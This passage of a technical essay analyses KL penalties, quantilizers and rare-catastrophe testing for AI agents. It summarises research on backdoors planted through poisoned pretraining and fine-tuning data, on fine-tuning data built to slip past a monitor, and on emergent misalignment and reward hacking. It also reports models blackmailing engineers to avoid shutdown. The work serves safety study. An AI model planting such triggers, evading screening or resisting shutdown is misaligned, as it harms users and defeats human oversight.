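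Another commenter objected that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. A ratio cap needs only the average hidden cost to be small. But if a few very rare texts account for most of that average, sampling is unlikely to reveal them, so the objection still matters in practice.

A third commenter suggested raising the model's ability gradually. The developers would train it on examples labeled with rewards, ask for results in the top 5% of those seen so far, add the outputs to the training data and repeat. They would always ask for the work of a pretty good biologist, but the standard for "pretty good" would gradually rise. Jermyn thought this better than asking directly for superhuman work, but found it quite plausible that a continuous path leads from an average person to a very dangerous model. Each round of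 quantilizing can also make a text up to 20 times as likely, and these caps multiply. If each round's outputs replaced the previous training data, five rounds could make a text 3.2 million times as likely as under the original model.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, discusses using a predictive model to plan how to reduce the danger from AI. It agrees with Jermyn that getting more from such a model means conditioning on something less likely, which adds *simulation risk*, roughly the risk that the model predicts what a malign AI would write. But it argues that the risk can be worth taking, because if the model assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing, conditioning on a good outcome can work much better than just hoping for one. So the starting probability matters as well as the strength of the conditioning.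 In the example above, if the deceptive AI wrote 1% of all plans instead of one in a million, it would account for about 9% of the merely competent ones.

### What models pick up from text about AI

Developers can influence that starting probability through the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would typically help an AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid shutdown. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents about AIs in similar situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. They left 1,503 scenarios out of these documents.

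| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect a small model's failure to follow the scenarios. That failure can't explain the drop to 9%, or to 6% in scenarios the added documents did not cover.

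Some of these differences between the base models survived tuning. After identical instruction tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model pretrained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on good examples. However, the model pretrained on bad examples behaved better after tuning than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues also found that adding good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so designers might be able to improve an existing model without repeating all of its pretraining.

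Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has offered a similar explanation for misbehavior in finished models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study in which models across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to The Next Web (2026), GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time in one scenario, and Anthropic blamed online stories and discussions of evil AI. This after-the-fact explanation is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it fits the results from the smaller models.

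### Backdoors in the pretraining text

An attacker can also plant harmful behavior in the training text. A *backdoor* is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

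The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control more of the web as models grow. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

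In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a dangerous action in models trained to operate a computer through typed commands. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text with ordinary-looking documents that associated file paths containing the word "anthropic" with a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. All the later training data was clean. Larger models were more vulnerable. When requests mentioned such a path, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of them, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

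Both studies concern the reference policy, and Hu and colleagues' results show that a test of it could be very misleading. On ordinary test requests, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in 0.0% of samples, and they were as capable as clean models. The backdoor hardly showed in the base model either, because that model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. It emerged with instruction tuning and survived training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. Estimating how often such rare behavior occurs requires methods designed to do so.

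The probability that such a reference policy does something catastrophic depends heavily on the situation. A success rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts implies an average of at least 7.8% per attempt. A 0.1-quantilizer whose proxy ranked the malicious command highly could therefore run it 78% of the time when the trigger was present. A penalty for leaving the reference policy offers no protection, because the reference policy already runs the dangerous command. If anything, the penalty would make the backdoor harder to train away.

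### Faults from later training

Fine-tuning can introduce faults of its own. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and the model then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. For example, it answered no when asked whether it was aligned with human values. Owain Evans, one of the team, said in a talk of the same name that the effect vanished when the training examples contained secure code, and almost vanished when the requests asked for insecure code and gave a reason. The affected model still refused most harmful requests, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training.

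The mixture of authors suggests an explanation. Someone who secretly slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but someone who writes one on request may be a teacher. If malicious authors start with a probability of 0.1% and are ten times as likely as other authors to write a secretly insecure answer, three such answers raise their probability to about 50%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that broad misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than learning only the narrow task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research that traced the internal features behind the effect to pretraining documents. On this explanation, the fine-tuning data brings out characters that the base model already contained.

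The strength of emergent misalignment is disputed. A commenter on *model organisms for emergent misalignment* points out that misalignment rates for one open model were only about 4–6%, and argues that the most striking results depended on how the researchers chose their test questions. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also found the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

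Screening the tuning data may not catch such problems. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to devise fine-tuning examples that would get past a monitor resembling Anthropic's and still leave a small test model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behavior in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favored Claude, which could practice against the monitor, and developers have other defenses. Still, designers who trust a tuned model because its training data passed a screen are relying on a check that an attacker can beat.

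Inspecting each part of the data separately can also fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model always to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But a copy fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

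The same pattern appeared with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria, under a prompt to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples were normal answers under a normal prompt. Under the grading prompt, a model trained only on the poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about the same as an untrained model. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt, the rate didn't rise.

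Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so either could account for the trait:

trait = w_task · x_task + w_trigger · x_trigger

Training tends to keep weights small, so the feature with the stronger signal gets most of the credit. If the task's signal is three times as strong as the trigger's, the task gets 90% of the credit and the trigger 10%. The trait then hardly shows in an ordinary conversation that mentions Michael. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which forces the task's weight toward zero and leaves the trigger to account for the whole trait. The model also predicts that clean answers *with* the trigger will weaken the backdoor, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that they did in every setup it tested.

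These are faults of later training, but they matter whenever the tuned model is the reference. They also weaken the earlier suggestion of training a student model on selected outputs. Anthropic has reported that traits can pass from a teacher to a student through data that looks harmless if both share a base model, so selecting safe-looking outputs may not be enough. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge in their summary, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, that the evidence so far comes from small models and artificial datasets. Some faults are also easier to remove when they enter late. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time, but clean preference training deactivated it.

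### Who still uses the penalty

Cohen and colleagues, who used the base model Mixtral as the reference in their experiment, wrote in 2024 that all the leading models were trained with a KL penalty. Practice has since become more varied. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as math problems whose answers a program can check. The developers of Kimi kept it to make training more stable. Both groups made their choice for performance reasons. The penalty slows learning and may not improve the result, and developers see less need for it when the reward is hard to fool.

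Ackermann and colleagues' experiments show why the type of reward matters. They trained small models on school math problems, using either rules or another language model as a judge to assign rewards. They also tried *gradient regularization*, which replaces the KL penalty with a preference for regions where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the reward. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

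| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty reduced accuracy or made little difference. When a judge gave the rewards, the larger model did worse after training without the penalty than it had before training. In the smaller model's runs without the penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while the model filled its answers with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularization did best throughout, although the researchers did not tune the KL penalty's strength for these tasks. But gradient regularization does not keep the model near a reference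 policy, so it does not guarantee anything about rare actions. It could also favor a wrong answer if the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region.

### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but move the reference policy. In a *reference reset*, they periodically replace the reference with the current policy and continue training from there. Suppose each round subtracts a penalty of β per nat of divergence from the reward R. If training reaches the optimum, the first round produces an exponential tilt of the original reference, π₀:

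π₁(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β)

The second round tilts π₁ in the same way, so the exponents add up. After *k* rounds,

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(k · R(a)/β)

which is the policy that a single round would produce with a penalty of β/k. In theory, then, resetting the reference is just a roundabout way to weaken the penalty.

Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference worked better than lowering the penalty by an equivalent amount. They trained models to summarize online posts, using one reward model as the proxy and a stronger one to represent true reward. Five rounds with resets at a penalty of 0.3 should match one round at 0.06. The proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Gradually lowering the penalty while keeping the original reference also helped, but less. For a model with one billion parameters, resets raised the share of summaries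 that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%.

Since the formula predicts identical policies, the difference must come from training that didn't reach the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to the long rounds between resets, which let the model settle where small changes to its parameters have little effect and the proxy is more accurate. On a broader set of instructions, however, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for one model size and worse for two others.

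Better summaries on average also provide no evidence about rare catastrophes. In the three-action example, the exponential tilt that met the aspiration caused the catastrophe 0.38% of the time. If the designers made that policy the new reference and applied the same penalty again, the probability of catastrophe would rise to about 94%. Designers who reset the reference therefore need to keep measuring the agent's divergence from the original reference, because that was the policy they had reasons to trust.

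## Testing a reference for rare catastrophic actions

Designers usually trust a reference policy because nobody has seen it do anything terrible. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the policy's actions people have observed, and on how much the agent might multiply the probability of actions they haven't observed. Before running any test, designers can define a catastrophe, decide how probable it may be under the agent, and calculate the highest probability the reference policy may give to catastrophic actions. They can then ask whether any feasible test could show that the reference policy stays below that limit.

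In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center defines catastrophic behavior strictly, as behavior that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is only undesirable. The designers also need a *catastrophe detector* that recognizes a catastrophic action from its description, since they can't carry out a sampled plan to see whether it ends in disaster.

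The tolerated probability has to refer to a definite unit, such as one action or one plan. At a risk of one in a million per action, an agent that takes a million actions a day causes one catastrophe a day on average. An agent that carries out one plan a day, at the same risk per plan, causes one about every 2,700 years. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

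### From a tolerated risk to a sample size

Suppose the designers tolerate a catastrophe probability of at most 10⁻⁶ and use a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. The quantilizer can make catastrophic actions up to 100 times as likely as the reference policy does, so the reference's catastrophic mass *d* must be at most 10⁻⁸.

To test whether the reference policy gives catastrophic actions a low enough probability, the designers draw *n* independent samples from it and judge each one. If that probability is *d*, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is (1 − *d*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *n* exceeds about 3/*d*. If all *n* samples are clean, the designers can therefore be 95% confident that *d* is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that *d* is below 10⁻⁸, they need about 300 million clean samples.

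| Limit on the agent | Largest catastrophic mass allowed | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| KL budget of one nat | about e^(−1,000,000) | about e^(1,000,000) |

The last row follows from the KL bound derived earlier. No amount of sampling could establish a probability mass that small. If the reference policy gave catastrophic actions a mass of 10⁻⁸, the KL budget would have to shrink to about 0.0000036 nats, which leaves the agent almost no freedom to improve on the reference policy. A KL budget therefore has to be combined with either a ratio cap or a reference policy that gives catastrophic actions a probability of exactly zero.

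Whether 300 million samples is feasible depends on the reference. If a clerk takes a thousand actions a day, a year of records from about 820 clerks is enough, and a large bank might have those. If the reference covers whole plans and each clerk produces one a day, the same test takes 820,000 years of one clerk's work. A language model can write 300 million plans, but a person or an automated judge has to check them. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless plan in 10,000, people have to review 30,000 false alarms.

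Designers who have settled on a proxy and a value of *q* can skip most of the judging. They still draw 300 million plans, but judge only the top 1% by proxy utility, since the quantilizer never uses the rest. If none of those three million plans is catastrophic, the quantilizer's own probability of catastrophe is below 10⁻⁶. Unlike a test of the whole reference policy, this result doesn't carry over to a different proxy.

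The reference policy also has to be considerably safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a mass of exactly 10⁻⁸, it would fail the test 95% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its mass can be at most about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### How far large tests have reached

OpenAI has run some of the largest tests of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed that model's last answer from each, and had a new model write a replacement. A language model then checked the new answer for 20 categories of misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

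According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had come from a single reference policy and contained no catastrophe, we could conclude only that the policy's probability of catastrophe was below about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could then cause a catastrophe up to 0.023% of the time, 230 times the tolerated probability. Williams and colleagues say that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of a million.

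The samples also have to come from situations like those the agent will face. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of about 21. The simulation predicted that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 messages, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If a test underestimated catastrophic mass by the same factor, the quantilizer's guarantee would weaken from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

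A model might also behave well because it recognizes the test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from an evaluation, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. Realism is harder to achieve for agents that use tools, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had access to the original code and past tool results, a model asked to pick the real coding session from a pair was right only about half the time.

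### Estimating rarer events

*Importance sampling* replaces most of the harmless samples with informative ones. The designers draw from a *proposal* policy, ν, which misbehaves often, and correct for the difference:

d ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ h(aᵢ) · ρ(aᵢ)/ν(aᵢ)

Here h(a) is 1 if the judge labels action *a* harmful and 0 otherwise. If the judge labels half the proposal's samples harmful, and those samples have an average ratio ρ/ν of 1/5,000, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 10⁻⁴.

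Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, created proposal distributions by adding a vector to a model's internal activations to make it less inclined to refuse. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Their plain-sampling results also show that a single answer reveals little about the risk. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, using its most probable words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

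The method fails silently if the proposal misbehaves in different ways from the reference. Suppose the steered model readily gives dangerous advice but almost never sabotages code. A thousand samples then contain no sabotage, and the estimate leaves it out. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events in small models, where the event was a single output token with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Searching for inputs that produced the token worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations. But in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that for the rarest tokens such searches often find no suitable input and estimate zero. The activation method they compared with these searches tends to overestimate instead, which they consider preferable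 when a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm.

Another approach, *multilevel splitting*, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If one plan in ten is somewhat dangerous, one in ten of those is more dangerous, and so on for eight levels, the worst plans have a probability of 10⁻⁸. The designers estimate each one-in-ten fraction separately, concentrating their samples on plans that reached the previous level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often 12 models write extremely long answers, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. But its prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the paper cautions that the results don't estimate how common the behavior is in real use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier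 and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single answer as the model writes it, shifting samples towards partial answers that seem likely to end badly.

Splitting only works if the designers can measure how close a plan is to catastrophe. This is easy for answer length, because a 10,000-word answer is clearly on the way to a 20,000-word one. But a command that deletes the customer records may have no milder version that the samples could pass through first.

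The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action from the network's structure, without needing bad examples. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. The probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the features are independent, which is too small to measure by sampling, but it is 1% if they always occur together. One way to make such estimates is to approximate the distribution of activations in each layer and pass the approximation on to the next. The Alignment Research Center calls this method fundamentally flawed because it loses information about how the layers are related. For example, suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next computes it again and checks whether the two agree. They always agree, but the method gives a probability of 50%.

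In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the Alignment Research Center reported its first clear success at beating sampling. The new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could with similar compute, with an error under 30%. But the networks were small and untrained, and the center expects trained networks to be much harder. The method can't yet estimate the catastrophic mass of any reference policy that designers would want to use.

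### Extrapolating from the worst cases

The average catastrophic mass can hide large differences between situations. Angell and colleagues estimated a 5 × 10⁻¹² probability that one model would answer a particular harmful question. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, the estimate rose to 0.15%. A ratio cap multiplies the mass in the agent's current situation, so designers also need to know the mass in the worst situation.

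Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict this from a small test. For each test query they measure the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted behavior, even if it is tiny. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

highest score among n queries ≈ A + B · ln n

They then extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could cause the catastrophe about a fifth of the time on the worst of 10,000 queries.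 On the worst of 100,000, the upper bound on its probability of causing the catastrophe is above 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries meant to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their test sizes, their method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

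For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed answer. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. The importance-sampling estimates from Angell and colleagues cover harmful answers in general and also predicted the worst cases among unseen queries well. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, and they assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test.

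### Triggers and delayed harm

Extrapolation works when the worst situations are more extreme versions of those in the test. It fails for a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. None of the ten worst test queries contains the trigger, so the fitted line carries no information about its effect. Splitting has the same problem if half a trigger has no effect.

A reference policy with a backdoor could pass even the full sampling test, because the test covers ordinary requests and an attacker can change which requests the agent receives. Suppose the trigger appears in one ordinary request in 100 million, and the reference policy runs a malicious command 8% of the time when it does. Its average catastrophic mass is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, well below the limit of 10⁻⁸. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could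 then run the command every time.

A model might also choose a trigger that nobody can put in a test. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a deceptive model that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve. Until someone solves it, the designers can't write the input that would expose the model.

Even if the sample contains the catastrophic action, the judge may not recognize it when the harm is delayed. A plan to install a useful program looks harmless if the program's hidden flaw matters only years later. More samples don't help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. Human track records have this weakness too. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators for about four decades before chemists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Someone in 1960 estimating the harm from refrigerator engineers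 would have been misled by their long, clean record.

If a judge has some chance of recognizing each kind of catastrophe, the designers can make up for its mistakes by drawing more samples, such as twice as many if it catches half of the catastrophes. But no sample size is enough if there is some kind it never recognizes. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* treats this as a separate problem from estimating small probabilities, since a model smarter than its judge could work out how to fool it.

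### Filtering the reference

Instead of only measuring the catastrophic actions, designers could try to remove them. They run a safety check on each action the reference policy proposes and discard those that fail. If s(a) is the probability that action *a* passes, the filtered reference policy is

ρ_F(a) = ρ(a) · s(a) / S,  where S = Σₐ ρ(a) · s(a)

S is the share of the reference's actions that pass. If a fraction *m* of the catastrophic mass slips through, the filtered reference policy has a catastrophic mass of

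d_F = d · m / S

A check that passes nearly all ordinary actions and misses 1% of catastrophes cuts the catastrophic mass about a hundredfold. For the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, the unfiltered mass then has to be at most about 10⁻⁶, which takes three million clean samples to show instead of 300 million. To show that the check misses less than 1% of catastrophes, the designers can test whether it catches all of 300 examples. This test is weak because people can only write examples of catastrophes they have thought of, and the check is most likely to miss those they haven't.

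A strict check can make matters worse. Suppose it passes 1% of all actions but 2% of catastrophic ones, perhaps because the catastrophic plans are unusually well written. Catastrophic actions then make up twice as large a share of the actions that pass as they did before filtering. A check can also be too slow or expensive to run on every action. The Alignment Research Center notes that blocking an action may itself be catastrophic when there is no safe alternative. For example, blocking a steering command could make a car crash in the middle of a bend.

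If the check catches every catastrophic action, filtering with a KL budget prevents them all. Those actions have zero probability under the filtered reference policy, so no agent with a finite KL divergence from it can take them. If the check misses any, the agent can seek out the ones it missed. The proxy and the check may well make the same mistakes, particularly if both are language models. For example, a false but convincing report of success could score highly on the proxy and pass the check.

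In the three-action example, an imperfect filter does little to help an exponential tilt. The reference policy took the catastrophic action once in a million times, the proxy scored that action at 100, and the aspiration was 0.9. The table shows the probability of catastrophe after filtering the reference policy with checks that each miss 1% of catastrophes, assuming they miss different ones. The last column adds a ratio cap of ten to the tilt.

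| Filtering | Catastrophic mass | Tilt's probability of catastrophe | With a ratio cap of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 0.38% | 10⁻⁵ |
| One check | 10⁻⁸ | 0.37% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Three checks | 10⁻¹² | 0.35% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Perfect check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A check that removes 99% of the reference policy's probability of catastrophe lowers the tilt's only from 0.38% to 0.37%. The tilt has to reach its aspiration, so the multiplier λ rises until the remaining catastrophes supply most of the missing utility. The tilt makes catastrophe about 3,800 times as likely as under the reference policy without the check, and about 370,000 times as likely with it. The ratio cap prevents this, so each check lowers the agent's risk by the same factor as the reference's.

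The capped agent gets nearly all its improvement from the good action, but its divergence from the unfiltered reference policy is 0.37 nats, compared with 0.028 for the uncapped tilt. A seemingly cautious KL budget, such as 0.1 nats, would therefore permit the dangerous uncapped agent and rule out the safer capped one. Designers who add a cap may have to loosen the budget.

A language-model agent can enforce the cap on each text it writes. It computes the probability of the whole text under both policies and discards the text if the ratio exceeds *c*. Discarding makes the remaining texts more likely, so if the agent keeps only half of what it writes, the true cap is 2*c*. A simpler method is to sample *n* plans from the filtered reference policy and return the best one, which caps the ratio to that policy at *n* without computing any probabilities.

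## When a learned reference misjudges what it copies

A learned reference policy may be less safe than the careful people it learned from, even if it predicts them well. Cohen and colleagues show that this can happen even when a model learns as much from its data as any method could. The model can be accurate on average and still be slightly wrong about what people never do, and a reward-seeking agent can turn those slight errors into large ones. Designers who can't test the policy for very rare actions therefore shouldn't trust it just because of where it came from.

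### Two directions of divergence

The reference policy β imitates people, whose policy τ is trusted, and the agent follows a policy π. Training β to predict people lowers KL(τ‖β), which averages over the people's actions, and the divergence budget limits KL(π‖β). But safety depends on KL(π‖τ), the agent's divergence from the people themselves, which can be large even when the other two are small.

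Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-line example. Suppose people never press a certain button, the imitator presses it 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly.

| Divergence | What keeps it small | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| KL(τ‖β) | Training | 0.005 nats |
| KL(π‖β) | The divergence budget | 0 |
| KL(π‖τ) | Nothing | Infinite |

The problem remains if the 0.5% is replaced by any other probability above zero, so better training solves it only if that probability reaches zero. Training also does little to correct the error, because an imitator that stopped pressing the button would predict people better by only 0.005 nats per action.

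*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds KL(β‖τ), the reverse of the divergence that earlier theory had covered. Its imitator blends the frequencies it has observed with a fixed distribution *p* over actions. With *N* observations of a situation and *n* possible actions, the bound includes the term

n/(N + n) · KL(p‖τ)

More data shrinks the first factor, but the second is infinite if *p* gives positive probability to any action people never take. The bound is therefore useless for the actions that matter most here, the ones careful people never take.

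A ratio cap has a milder form of the same weakness. A 0.1-quantilizer that uses this imitator could press the button 5% of the time. The cap still limits the agent to ten times the imitator's rate, but that rate reflects what the imitator failed to learn and can't be inferred from the people's clean record.

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an earlier essay, warned that training an algorithm to imitate a person doesn't guarantee that it will do only what the person would do. In its example, the designers want a robot to stack blocks successfully but slowly. The person it imitates never does this, so the usual measures of similarity don't favor the right behavior.

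### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for the agent

The main theorem concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method that predicts by treating every computer program as a hypothesis. As in the earlier scheme of random programs, a program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and each observation shifts weight toward the programs that predicted it well. When the observations are a record of what people did, the method becomes a Bayesian imitator, and its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

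If an event *E* has never happened, then for every program that describes the people, there is a longer one that behaves identically until *E* happens and then pursues the highest proxy utility it can find. The longer program needs Δ bits of extra code to recognize *E*, compute the utility function, search for a good policy and decide when a policy is good enough.

Since *E* has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions at every step, and no observation has favored either. The longer one still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one. Adding up over all the programs, the imitator gives a total weight of at least 2^(−Δ) to the hypothesis that people will start maximizing after *E*. If π\* is the maximizing policy, then for every sequence of actions after *E*

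β(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π\*(actions)

An agent that switches to π\* when *E* happens therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ · ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit of Δ, over the rest of its run, however long that is. If Δ is 30 bits, the agent can maximize forever with a total divergence of at most about 21 nats.

Suppose the data covers 10,000 days of work by bank clerks, and the power never failed on any of them. The hypotheses "a careful clerk" and "a careful clerk who empties the accounts during a power cut" then fit the data equally well. If the exception takes 20 bits to describe, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight, both after ten days and after 10,000. An imitator acting alone would almost never empty the accounts, but an agent whose proxy rewards the theft can make it certain with a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the imitator.

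A power cut in which the clerks behave normally would discredit that hypothesis, but other events would still be unprecedented. More data helps only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they have occurred, so the unprecedented events that remain take longer to describe. This happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

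Time step numbers illustrate how slow this is. Any run that doubles in length passes a step whose number is a power of two, and a program can identify that step by its exponent alone. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2²⁰, and after a trillion it is 2⁴⁰. Writing the number 40 takes about one bit more than writing 20, so a million times as much data adds only about 0.7 nats to the divergence needed for the switch. The agent can also follow the imitator until the event occurs, using none of its divergence budget, and then use all of it.

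The inequality limits every individual ratio as well as the average, so a quantilizer over whole runs could also make the switch if its cap were looser than 2^Δ. A tighter cap still helps a lot. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of 2⁻²⁰, a cap of 100 limits the agent's probability of switching to about 0.01%, while a KL budget of one nat allows nearly 10%.

### How much the idealization matters

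The theorem doesn't specify the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of the extra code small, since it only has to implement a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even short code can take hundreds or thousands of bits. At 1,000 bits, the switch would use about 690 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 20 nats for a whole task is unsafe. The theorem is more worrying for designers who set the budget per token, because at 0.01 nats per token, an agent's total budget reaches 1,000 nats after 100,000 tokens.

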